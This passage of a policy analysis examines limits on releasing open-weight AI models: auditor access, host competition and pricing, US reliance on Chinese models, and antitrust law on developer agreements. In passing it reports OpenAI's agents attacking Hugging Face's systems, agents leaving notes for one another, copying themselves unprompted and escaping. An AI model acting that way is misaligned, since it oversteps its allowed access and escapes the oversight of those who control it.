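| Wijk and colleagues | Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Agents' records, on OpenAI's premises | No |

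The table leaves out many smaller projects by students and volunteers who could never have negotiated access with a laboratory. Still, the most informative study of agents exceeding their limits used records of what those agents did. OpenAI could have published both models' weights without revealing those records.

How much a limit reduces transparency also depends on how many models it covers. If it applied only to the strongest new models, researchers could still study smaller new ones and the open models already in circulation. Those models would have been enough for Arditi and colleagues, but they might not be enough for research on dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable agents, which is the behaviour that matters most here.

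### Can approved auditors replace open inspection?

Supporters of limits reply that structured access and independent audits can provide scrutiny without open release. This depends first on who chooses the auditors. Wijk and colleagues could investigate only because OpenAI invited them, and a developer that expects an embarrassing result may not invite anyone. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before its release, and that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results.

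The EU's arrangement is more independent. Under Articles 3 and 4 of the July regulation, the Commission appoints the experts, generally after an open call. It checks whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with the developer and looks at any contracts between them over at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an appointment but cannot appoint experts itself. One weakness is that the Commission must first decide to investigate, and Article 92 gives a professor who suspects a problem with a model no right to examine it.

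Limits on what auditors may publish also reduce transparency. The EU's experts must keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential, and Article 92 does not require anyone to publish the findings. The authorities could therefore learn that a model tends to resist being stopped without the companies that rely on it finding out. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. Some confidentiality is sensible, because a full account of how an agent escaped could help other people reproduce the escape, but it is harder to justify concealing that the escape happened.

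European law already offers a better approach to outside research. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. National regulators decide who qualifies, and the researchers must commit to making their results public free of charge. Under a similar rule for AI, universities could apply to study a closed model on secure machines, and the regulator, not the developer, would decide who gets access. Approval takes time, though, and a regulator can approve only a limited number of teams.

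The number of teams matters because different people look for different things. If ten approved teams work independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a certain fault, there is an 89% chance that at least one finds it. Public weights might attract hundreds of less expert people, and if each has a 1% chance, about 220 of them working independently would have the same chance between them. Both the percentages and the independence are assumptions. Ten teams trained in the same methods may all miss the same fault, which would give outsiders a larger advantage than calculated here.

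For loss of control, when a fault is found can matter more than how likely it is to be found. If approved teams find that an agent copies itself without being told to, the developer can correct it before release. But once anyone can download the model, a publisher who learns of the fault from an outsider can only issue a warning, so public inspection works best for faults that are safe to discover late.

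Even generous structured access usually ends when the developer withdraws the model. With an open-weight model, researchers can rerun an experiment years later with better tools and check whether the original result holds. Nobody outside OpenAI can now use the deactivated prototype from the July attack to test the explanation that Wijk and colleagues gave. A law could require developers to deposit a sealed copy of such a model with a public institute. That would preserve the evidence for later study, but the institute would have to protect the weights from theft.

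## What limits on release do to competition

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it and at what price. If a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. A newcomer can build a product on a model it could not afford to train, and a customer who dislikes one supplier's terms can get the same model from another. A release limit removes these options for the models it covers.

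### From one seller to several hosts

Suppose a host spends $1 on computing for every million tokens it sells. At a price of $P per million, customers buy 100 − 10P billion tokens a day, so they buy 90 billion at $1 and none at $10. A single seller earns the most by charging $5.50. It then sells 45 billion tokens a day and makes $4.50 above cost on each million.

If the developer publishes the weights, other companies can host the model. Hosts have to rent chips in advance, which limits how much each can serve. In a standard economic model where n identical hosts each choose how much to supply, the price settles at (10 + n)/(n + 1). If instead every host could serve the whole market and customers cared only about price, two hosts would be enough to push the price down to $1, because each could win all the customers by undercutting the other. The table uses the standard model and assumes that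 the developer remains one of the hosts and spent $8 million on training, the earlier estimate for a model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Hosts | Price per million tokens | Tokens sold per day | Developer's daily income above running costs | Time to recover $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | 45 billion | $202,500 | 40 days |
| 2 | $4.00 | 60 billion | $90,000 | 89 days |
| 4 | $2.80 | 72 billion | $32,400 | 247 days |
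| 9 | $1.90 | 81 billion | $8,100 | 988 days |

Customers gain most from the first few extra hosts. The last column shows why developers keep strong models closed. With nine hosts, the developer needs 2.7 years to recover its costs, and a better model would replace this one long before then. A company that publishes a strong model therefore needs other income, such as licence fees, government support or sales of something else.

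Kimi K3 did not follow this pattern at first. Most of its seven hosts charged Moonshot's own price on the day the weights were released. Scarce computing power may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reports that demand for K3 pushed Moonshot so close to capacity that it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. A host whose chips are all busy gains nothing by cutting its price. Moonshot's licence also requires large resellers to negotiate with it, and any fee they pay would keep their prices up.

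Other measurements show more of the expected effect. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares the official price of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with the cost of sending the same requests through a router, a service that picks a host for each request. The official price was 7,355 yuan and the routed cost was 4,577, a saving of 38%. The routed cost was calculated, not measured in a trial. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routed traffic ran about 90% faster than the official service over about a million requests.

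Companies that host the same weights do not necessarily provide the same service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested competing hosts of six open models in three rounds. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict answer quality or availability. One host's copy did almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

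This also matters for loss of control, because customers who cannot tell from the price list that a host has degraded the model probably cannot tell how carefully it watches for runaway agents either. A host that skips monitoring can charge less, so competition between hosts could weaken one of the few forms of supervision that remain after publication, though He and colleagues did not study monitoring.

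### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) finds that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance attract American companies to these models, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price and performance. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes the danger as having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

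*America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It also reports that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes all of the first figure, 60%, to Chinese models, while Uren includes American open models in it. If Uren is right, the Chinese share must be below 60%.

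The figure also measures tokens rather than spending. If open-weight tokens cost a thirtieth as much as closed ones, a 60% share of tokens would be less than 5% of spending. At a tenth of the price, it would be 13%. Closed developers could therefore lose most of the traffic on OpenRouter and still collect most of the revenue.

The OpenRouter data leave out models that companies run on their own machines, so in that respect they understate the use of open models. The House report warns that router data could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually sensitive to price, since they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models.

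The price ratio of "up to 30 times" is the top of a range, and it compares prices per token rather than per finished job. Suppose a Chinese model costs a thirtieth as much per token as an American one but uses three times as many tokens, and the customer has to run half the jobs twice. The work then costs about a seventh as much as on the American model, which is still a large saving. Uren notes that the House report did not evaluate what companies pay to run open models themselves.

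Comparing prices at one date cannot show how much closed developers would charge if nobody published weights, but customers' behavior gives some indication. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that even large price differences did not move all customers to cheaper models. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94 per million tokens and a small Qwen model cost $0.05, yet customers used Claude far more. The study concludes that closed developers keep pricing power for the most important work, while open models take on high-volume, cheaper work. If so, a limit on open models would raise prices most for routine work.

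That study came out before Kimi K3. By July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones, and that the leading American models risked becoming expensive niche products.

### Entry and switching at three firms

The House committees examined three companies in detail. The table combines accounts from Uren and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), with Anysphere's plans taken from Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

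| Company | How it used Chinese open models | What it told investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models on American servers handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls | Closed models offered "limited flexibility" |
| DoorDash | Deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | It could leave most of them almost immediately, but replacing one could take six months |
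| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | Built its own flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | It would explore phasing out Chinese models |

Anysphere, the clearest example of market entry, sold a coding model under its own name without training the base model. A supplier of a closed model could have refused to allow this, or cut off Anysphere's access later. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of the US agency NTIA's 2024 report on open weights, notes that incumbents may cut off start-ups that threaten them. NTIA expects open models to lower the cost of entering markets for AI-powered products.

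Open weights did not keep Anysphere independent, however. Mint reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August at an implied value of $60 billion. Cursor said it was considering a move away from Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. But SpaceX also has a commercial reason to replace Moonshot's models, because it develops Grok.

DoorDash's experience shows that switching hosts is easier than switching models. Publishing a model's weights lets a company move them to another host and expect broadly the same behaviour. It does much less to help the company change models, which may require rewriting instructions, repeating tests and retraining whatever it had customised.

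Three companies cannot represent the whole economy, and the committees chose them because they used Chinese models. A company that tried an open model and went back to a closed one would not have appeared in the investigation.

### Are the low prices real?

Part of the price gap may come from subsidies. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* describes a more ordinary business strategy, in which Chinese companies sell models at a loss to attract developers who will later pay for cloud computing, support and contracts. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), thinks China is using state money to eliminate competition.

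A company that sells below cost to drive out its rivals has to raise prices afterwards to recover its losses, and American courts consider whether it is likely to recover them. Open weights make those losses harder to recover because customers can keep using an old model without paying the developer, so a new one has to be worth its higher price. But this protection weakens as the old model falls behind, and the developer can withhold the weights of its next model or tighten its licence. According to the House report, this is already happening in licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

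In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications. The developer gives away the weights and sells the products around them, which leaves users dependent on it. The House chairmen also cite Huawei, because Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese firm. Replacing a model may be cheaper, if DoorDash's estimates are typical, but a company first has to know which model its product contains. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

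Stanford HAI finds that Chinese developers are trying varied ways to make money from open models, and that their long-term viability is uncertain. A government should therefore not count on today's prices lasting, whether or not it limits release. An American limit would make little sense as a response to Chinese subsidies, because it would bind American publishers, who are most likely to offer an alternative, and leave Moonshot and Alibaba free to keep releasing subsidized models.

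### Chips, clouds and the purchase of Hugging Face

Some critics who worry about concentration don't see open weights as the cure. According to the NTIA chapter, open weights would probably have little effect on competition between developers of the most advanced models, because training such models takes so much computing power. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, when leading universities had hundreds. At $20,000 each, Meta's chips would cost about $7 billion. By comparison, planners of a national computing resource for American researchers had asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

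NTIA also warns that open weights can create a false impression of competition. Dozens of companies may offer products based on open models while a few firms own most of the computing power behind them. According to one comment it cites, large cloud companies have no obligation to host open models and could make rivals' models harder or more expensive to use. Closed developers also keep an advantage in data because they can learn from their users' requests, while a developer that publishes its weights usually cannot see how people use them.

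Large firms can profit from giving models away. In the price example, the move from one host to nine cut the price by about two thirds and increased use by 80%. The developer lost most of its income, but the companies that sold or rented out the chips gained customers. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to offer Meta's open model, although this might have reduced the value of its investment in OpenAI. A spokesperson said that more choice of models would help extend Microsoft's position in cloud computing.

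Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face shows how control can shift to another part of the industry. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed the $12.93 billion deal and promised to keep Hugging Face open. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train and run advanced models, and most people find open models on Hugging Face. Nvidia profits from open models because each company that runs one needs chips, so it has little reason to close the site. But it could favour models that run best on its chips, rank competitors' software lower or learn early what other companies are building.

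A release limit would not reduce that power, and one that relied on Hugging Face to remove restricted models would give its owner more influence over which models people can find. The purchase could also matter for loss of control, since Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents. That scrutiny is more valuable if the company is independent of the large AI developers, many of which are Nvidia's customers.

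### A formal model of openness rules

The game-theoretic model of openness penalties by Qiu and colleagues also covers companies that adapt someone else's AI model. A "generalist" has trained a general-purpose model with performance α₀, and a "specialist" can adapt it to a particular job and raise its performance to α₁. They first bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model. The generalist then chooses an openness ω between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

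More openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist but also makes it pay more of the running costs, at a rate c. The generalist loses direct revenue as it opens the model and gains reputation instead. The specialist's best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.01, the specialist improves the model by 0.03 at an openness of 0.1, by 0.19 at 0.5 and by 0.42 at 0.9.

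A penalty for falling below the openness threshold can benefit both companies if the original model is weak, because the specialist's improvements create revenue for them to share. If the original is strong, the rule mostly moves income from the generalist to the specialist. When the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed, as in the earlier example, and both companies lose. If the threshold and penalty are both extreme, the generalist may withdraw the product.

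Unlike these rules, which reward openness, a release limit caps it. Qiu and colleagues did not model such a cap, but their formula for the specialist gives an idea of its effect. If a limit reduces openness from 0.5 to 0.1 and δ stays the same, the improvement shrinks by 0.16. That is more than the entire initial performance of a model that starts at 0.1, but only about 3% of the initial performance of a model that starts at 5. In practice, the companies would bargain again after the rule changed, so δ would probably change too.

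This suggests that limiting the release of strong AI models harms the companies that adapt them proportionally less than limiting the release of weak ones. The model also predicts that developers increasingly prefer to stay closed as performance rises, even without regulation. This prediction fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's best AI models but not Kimi K3. The model leaves out competition between developers and has no independent hosts who could undercut each other, so it is more useful for understanding who adapts an AI model than for predicting its price.

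### What competition authorities have said

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority initially took a favourable view of openness, listing a lasting diversity of business models, both open and closed, among its principles for the market for these models in September 2023. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote in July 2024 that open-weight models could drive innovation, reduce costs and give consumers more choice. But FTC staff had warned a year earlier that a company might use openness to attract customers and data, then close its system once those customers depended on it.

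In July 2024, the European Commission, the UK Competition and Markets Authority, the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. It focused on control of chips, computing power, data and expertise, on large firms extending their existing power into AI, and on partnerships that let those firms steer the market. Its principles were fair dealing, interoperability and choice. It did not treat publishing model weights as a remedy for all these problems.

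These statements support open models in general, but they do not settle what should happen when a safety rule forbids publication. They also came out before Chinese developers led the open market. A competition authority can investigate a company that abuses its power or block a merger, but it generally cannot overturn a limit that a legislature has passed. (Competition law would apply directly to an agreement between developers to withhold their weights.)

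Since its revision in 2022, China's Anti-Monopoly Law has required agencies to review how new rules for business would affect competition. A limit on open release could require such a review. But regulations from 2024 allow exceptions for national security, which is one of the purposes of China's export controls, so the review is more likely to make a ministry justify a limit than to stop it. The 2022 revision also forbade companies to use data, algorithms or technology for monopolistic conduct. China's regulator can also examine foreign mergers that may restrict competition in China, which could include Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

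### The July letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute over motives became public in July 2026, when more than 70 companies signed the letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. The signatories had their own money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips for running models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Google also rents out computing power, but it sells closed models too, so open competition would help one of its businesses and hurt the other. Companies that build products on open models want to keep their choice of suppliers.

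Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei answered critics by citing his warnings about misuse and authoritarian states, and denied wanting to protect American companies from Chinese competition.

Anthropic nevertheless has a lot to lose from open models. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) observes that the business model of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depends on keeping control of their weights. Customers who run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 for coding could otherwise be paying Anthropic. A limit on publishing weights would do little direct harm to Anthropic, which does not publish its own leading models, and could remove some of its cheapest competitors. But the June 2026 export directive showed that safety and security rules can also hurt a leading closed developer.

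Safety rules can favour large firms even when their proponents are sincere. Suppose a regulator requires $2 million of tests before any model's release. This adds 25% to the cost of an $8 million model but only 0.4% to the cost of a $500 million one. The smaller developer may give up, leaving the larger one with one fewer competitor. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, told the NTIA that policymakers should think clearly about the consequences of such barriers. A threshold that exempts smaller developers reduces this effect, and so does a publicly funded testing service.

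Examining a rule's design is more useful than guessing at its supporters' motives. A limit looks more like protection for incumbents if it ignores what closed developers' agents can do, if the companies it benefits run the tests, or if it restricts a model no more dangerous than one already on sale. A rule aimed at loss of control would have to cover internal and hosted models as well as openly released ones, because agents from closed laboratories caused the worst known incident.

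### If a limit covers only the strongest models

Under a narrow limit, competition from open models would still restrict a closed developer's prices. Suppose the strongest model is worth $8 per million tokens to a customer and costs $1 to run. An open model worth $5 is available for $1, which leaves the customer a gain of $4. The customer will pay at most $4 for the stronger model, because above that price the open model is the better deal. That maximum equals the $1 running cost plus the $3 difference in value between the two models.

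| Rule | Value of the best open model | Highest price for the strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, and many hosts offer the strongest model | $8 | About $1 |
| Limit on the strongest model only, close substitute | $7 | $2 |
| Limit on the strongest model only, weaker substitute | $5 | $4 |
| Limit on every useful open model | None | $8 |

Some evidence suggests that the difference in value is small for many customers. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says Chinese models have 90% of the capabilities of American ones. However, traffic on OpenRouter suggests that some customers will pay a great deal for the remaining 10%. A narrow limit would hurt those customers most, while Airbnb's support assistant and many other routine services could continue with models the limit did not cover. Even Composer 2 might have been possible under the size test in China's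 draft, since Kimi K2.5 was below the 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

A limit that starts narrow may become more restrictive over time. If it forbids publication above a fixed level of capability or training compute, closed models will continue to improve while open ones stop at the threshold. Suppose that after two years the strongest closed model is worth $14 and the best permitted open one is still worth $7. The highest price the closed model's developer can charge rises from $2 to $8, even though the rule has not changed. A legislator could prevent this by raising the threshold as the frontier moves, but that would allow the release of ever stronger agents. A fixed threshold is better for preventing loss of control, unless defences improve as fast as the models, but a moving one is better for competition. More careful drafting cannot remove this conflict.

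If a narrow American limit leaves foreign developers such as Moonshot free to publish equivalent models, American customers keep their low prices but American publishers lose their place in the market. The House committees propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing, federal purchases and lawful access to American frontier models for training. This could strengthen competition, but it would also put more capable weights into circulation, so it cannot make up for a limit that covers the same models.

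Another remedy would let hosts compete without making the weights public. None of the nine hosts in the price example needed the public to have the weights. A regulator could require a developer with market power to license a restricted model to several approved hosts for a reasonable fee. The hosts would compete on price and service, and each could shut down the copies it ran. Customers could switch hosts without changing models, and hosts could offer fine-tuning without giving customers the weights.

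Under this arrangement the weights would be in more places, so thieves would have more targets, and an emergency shutdown would require every host to cooperate. Customers could not run the model on their own machines, which some organisations need to do for confidential work. The licence fee would set a minimum price, and a dominant developer would have good reason to set the fee high or to delay, as Google has with its search data. The regulator would have to judge which hosts monitor their customers well enough, because a price war between careless hosts would restore much of the danger the limit was meant to prevent.

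## Agreements among developers not to release

Developers could limit open release without a new law by agreeing not to publish model weights. Competition law may forbid such an agreement between rivals, although it rarely blocks the same limit when a legislature imposes it.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how antitrust risk depends on why companies act. Under the proposal, companies would pause AI development when a model fails a test of dangerous abilities. Companies do not break American antitrust law if each decides to pause on its own or if a law requires them all to pause, but they take a considerable legal risk if they sign a contract to pause together. The same reasoning applies to withholding model weights.

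Encouragement from officials does not by itself remove the antitrust risk. In the 1930s, American oil companies propped up petrol prices through a joint buying programme, and later argued that the government had known about it and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity (*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*).

### How an American court would proceed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. If three developers that normally publish their model weights promised one another in writing to publish no new ones for a year, a court would first look for an agreement, and the written promise would be one. Without it, plaintiffs would need other evidence of an agreement, because rivals may lawfully copy one another's decisions.

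A current lawsuit may depend on this point. In September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies that provide them, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The subscribers rely largely on public statements of 12 September, when leaders of the other three companies endorsed an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling for a slower pace (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Praising a rival's essay is much weaker evidence of an agreement than signing a contract. The case was still running in mid-November, when a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

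Once plaintiffs have proved an agreement, the court chooses between two standards. It condemns some kinds of agreement "per se", without measuring their effects. It judges most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. Agreements between rivals to restrict output usually belong to the first group. A joint promise to withhold weights resembles such an agreement, since it keeps other hosts from selling the model. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, treats the choice of standard as decisive, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement in the per se group.

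The three developers could argue that the rule of reason should apply because judges have little experience with agreements about model weights. Felstead notes that courts have sometimes accepted inexperience as a reason to look more closely. Even then, the developers would have to show that their promise benefits competition, and they could still lose if a less restrictive arrangement would have the same benefits. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. The FTC, state governments and customers can also sue, and customers who win recover three times their losses.

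### The engineers who refused to bid

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to quote competing prices, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, producing unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges could not ask whether it was good or bad for a particular industry.

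If three developers agreed to withhold weights because competition leads them to publish unsafe models, they would be making the same argument that the National Society of Professional Engineers made for its ban on competitive bidding. They could not distinguish their case by showing that a runaway agent could harm people who never used the model, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. Better evidence of the danger might not help either, because the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition made engineering unsafe.

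The ruling still allows some agreements about safety. Rivals can set a technical standard that helps customers compare products or makes products work together, because these benefits promote competition. But they cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned several antitrust experts. One thinks the 1978 decision arguably prevents authorities from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. Another thinks the rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation. They can both be right if the cooperation leaves each company free to decide what to release.

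### Article 101 and benefits to consumers

Article 101 of the EU treaty leaves somewhat more room for a safety argument. Its first paragraph forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states, and specifically mentions limits on production and technical development. If an authority finds that the agreement's object was to restrict competition, it need not prove an actual effect.

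In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. Developers that agree to hold back a type of release could face a similar case.

The third paragraph exempts an agreement if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only the restrictions needed for that benefit, and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies have to prove all four conditions. In 1999, the European Commission exempted an agreement between washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. Buyers would pay more for a machine but save on electricity, and the environment would benefit.

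The earlier example, in which nine hosts brought the price down from $5.50 to $1.90 per million tokens, shows roughly what the developers would have to prove. If a customer's gain is the difference between what the tokens are worth to them and what they pay, the lower price is worth about $227,000 a day to all customers together. Withholding the weights for a year would cost them about $83 million. If a loss of control would cost the same customers $10 billion, the agreement would have to lower its probability by about 0.8 percentage points to make up for the higher price. Nobody can yet support an estimate that precise. The developers would also have to explain why each could not delay its own release without an agreement.

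The condition that competition must survive also makes it harder to keep strong agents from careless operators. If Moonshot and other publishers stay outside the agreement, customers still have plenty of choice, but careless operators can download a strong agent. If every capable publisher joins, the agreement might considerably delay the release of such agents, but it would eliminate much of the competition between open models.

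### Three agreements compared

| Agreement | American law | EU law | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share technical facts about dangerous behaviour | Rule of reason, low risk | Low risk | Adding prices, customers or release plans |
| Adopt a common test before release | Usually rule of reason, moderate risk | Depends on its terms | A binding pass mark, or control of the test by a few large firms |
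| Promise not to publish weights for a year | Probably illegal per se | Probably a restriction by object, and hard to exempt | Adding more publishers to the agreement |

Sharing information is the safest form of cooperation under antitrust law. Suppose a developer finds its agents leaving notes for one another on a shared system, as OpenAI's agents did from May 2026, and within two days sends its rivals a technical description so that they can check their own systems. Each company still decides for itself what to build, release and charge. In a 2014 policy statement, US antitrust authorities took a favourable view of similar exchanges about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for AI but cautions that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the timing of releases. If the developer adds that it will delay its own model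 until March and hopes its rivals will do the same, the message is no longer purely technical.

A common test is riskier because those who write it can use it against competitors. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to vote at a meeting on a widely used electrical safety code, and kept plastic conduit out of the code by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability (*Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, 1988). AI companies could similarly design a test that only a closed model could pass.

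The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge recognised standards bodies under the rule of reason, but it does not protect all the companies taking part. Developers would be legally safest if an independent body wrote the test with input from small developers, and if each company decided for itself what to do with a model that failed. Felstead discusses a stricter scheme in which all developers would use the same auditor and would all have to pause if one developer's model failed the test. He thinks an objective test and an independent auditor might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but one company's result would still restrict its rivals' output.

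The safest agreement also helps prevent loss of control. A warning from another company before the attack on Hugging Face might have helped OpenAI recognise the signs sooner.

### The request for a safe harbour

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss safety without breaking antitrust law. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. However, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*).

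In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Press accounts describe the bill as permission to share information, but it would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release, development or testing of AI if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They would not have to wait for approval.

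The bill covers theft and misuse, such as weapons development. It also covers AI that substantially reduces the ability of its developer or the authorities to monitor, contain or switch it off, which is close to loss of control. The promise to withhold weights for a year could therefore qualify for protection. But if someone sued, the developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was virtually their only purpose. A closed developer whose sales would rise when rivals stopped publishing might struggle to prove this. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

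It was unclear in early December whether any of this would become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the bill included the Schiff-Banks text. Congress was still negotiating the bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

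Official guidance may be easier to obtain. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. General advice is scarcer, because the authorities withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. But guidance would not bind customers who bring private lawsuits, and it could not make an agreement lawful if the courts considered it illegal per se.

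### The Manhattan Institute's bargain

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a safe-harbour exemption that would let laboratories cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. Its plan, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, would require any laboratory claiming the exemption to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version had passed independent risk tests. Other companies would gain American models to host and adapt.

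The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The institute concedes that American laboratories would have to publish models that are strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to release, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. It thinks some models meet all these conditions, though the range may be narrow.

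Laboratories may not find the bargain attractive enough. In the price example, the developer lost about $194,000 a day, or $71 million a year, when its model went from one seller to nine hosts. A laboratory would accept that loss only if the exemption were worth more to it, and OpenAI says it can hold its current safety talks without an exemption. A laboratory could lose less by publishing an older model that earned little, but customers would then have less reason to choose that model over Kimi K3.

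### Objections from both sides

People worried about loss of control have good reason to oppose the Manhattan Institute's bargain. A model that beats the best Chinese alternative is stronger than anything already available for download, so each successful release would make agents that nobody can recall more capable. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on testers, because failing a model would break a promise to the companies waiting for it. The institute can reply that American models may be safer than the Chinese ones people use now. It cites a 2025 government study in which attackers could take over agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often as agents built on leading American ones. But the study is evidence about misuse and does not show which agents would stay within their owners' instructions.

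The competition objection concerns who benefits from an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson suspects that the companies want barriers against challengers, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Large closed developers could use an exemption to agree on tests that smaller firms cannot afford, or to coordinate against the distillation that helps rivals catch up. The Schiff-Banks bill only partly addresses this concern. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists price-fixing, market division and boycotts among the things that would stay illegal, but the clause in the bill that excludes them refers only to information sharing, not to agreements that delay a release. The requirement of a pure safety purpose would probably exclude open price-fixing, but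 a boycott that its members described as a safety measure would be harder to judge.

Another objection, on safety grounds, is that the exemption would let private companies decide which dangers justify a delay and when the delay should end. The bill would keep their notices to the Justice Department secret, so outside researchers could not check whether the stated risk was real. It also would not require developers to join or remain in an agreement, so a developer could leave and publish its weights the next day.

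## Rules that grade release by risk

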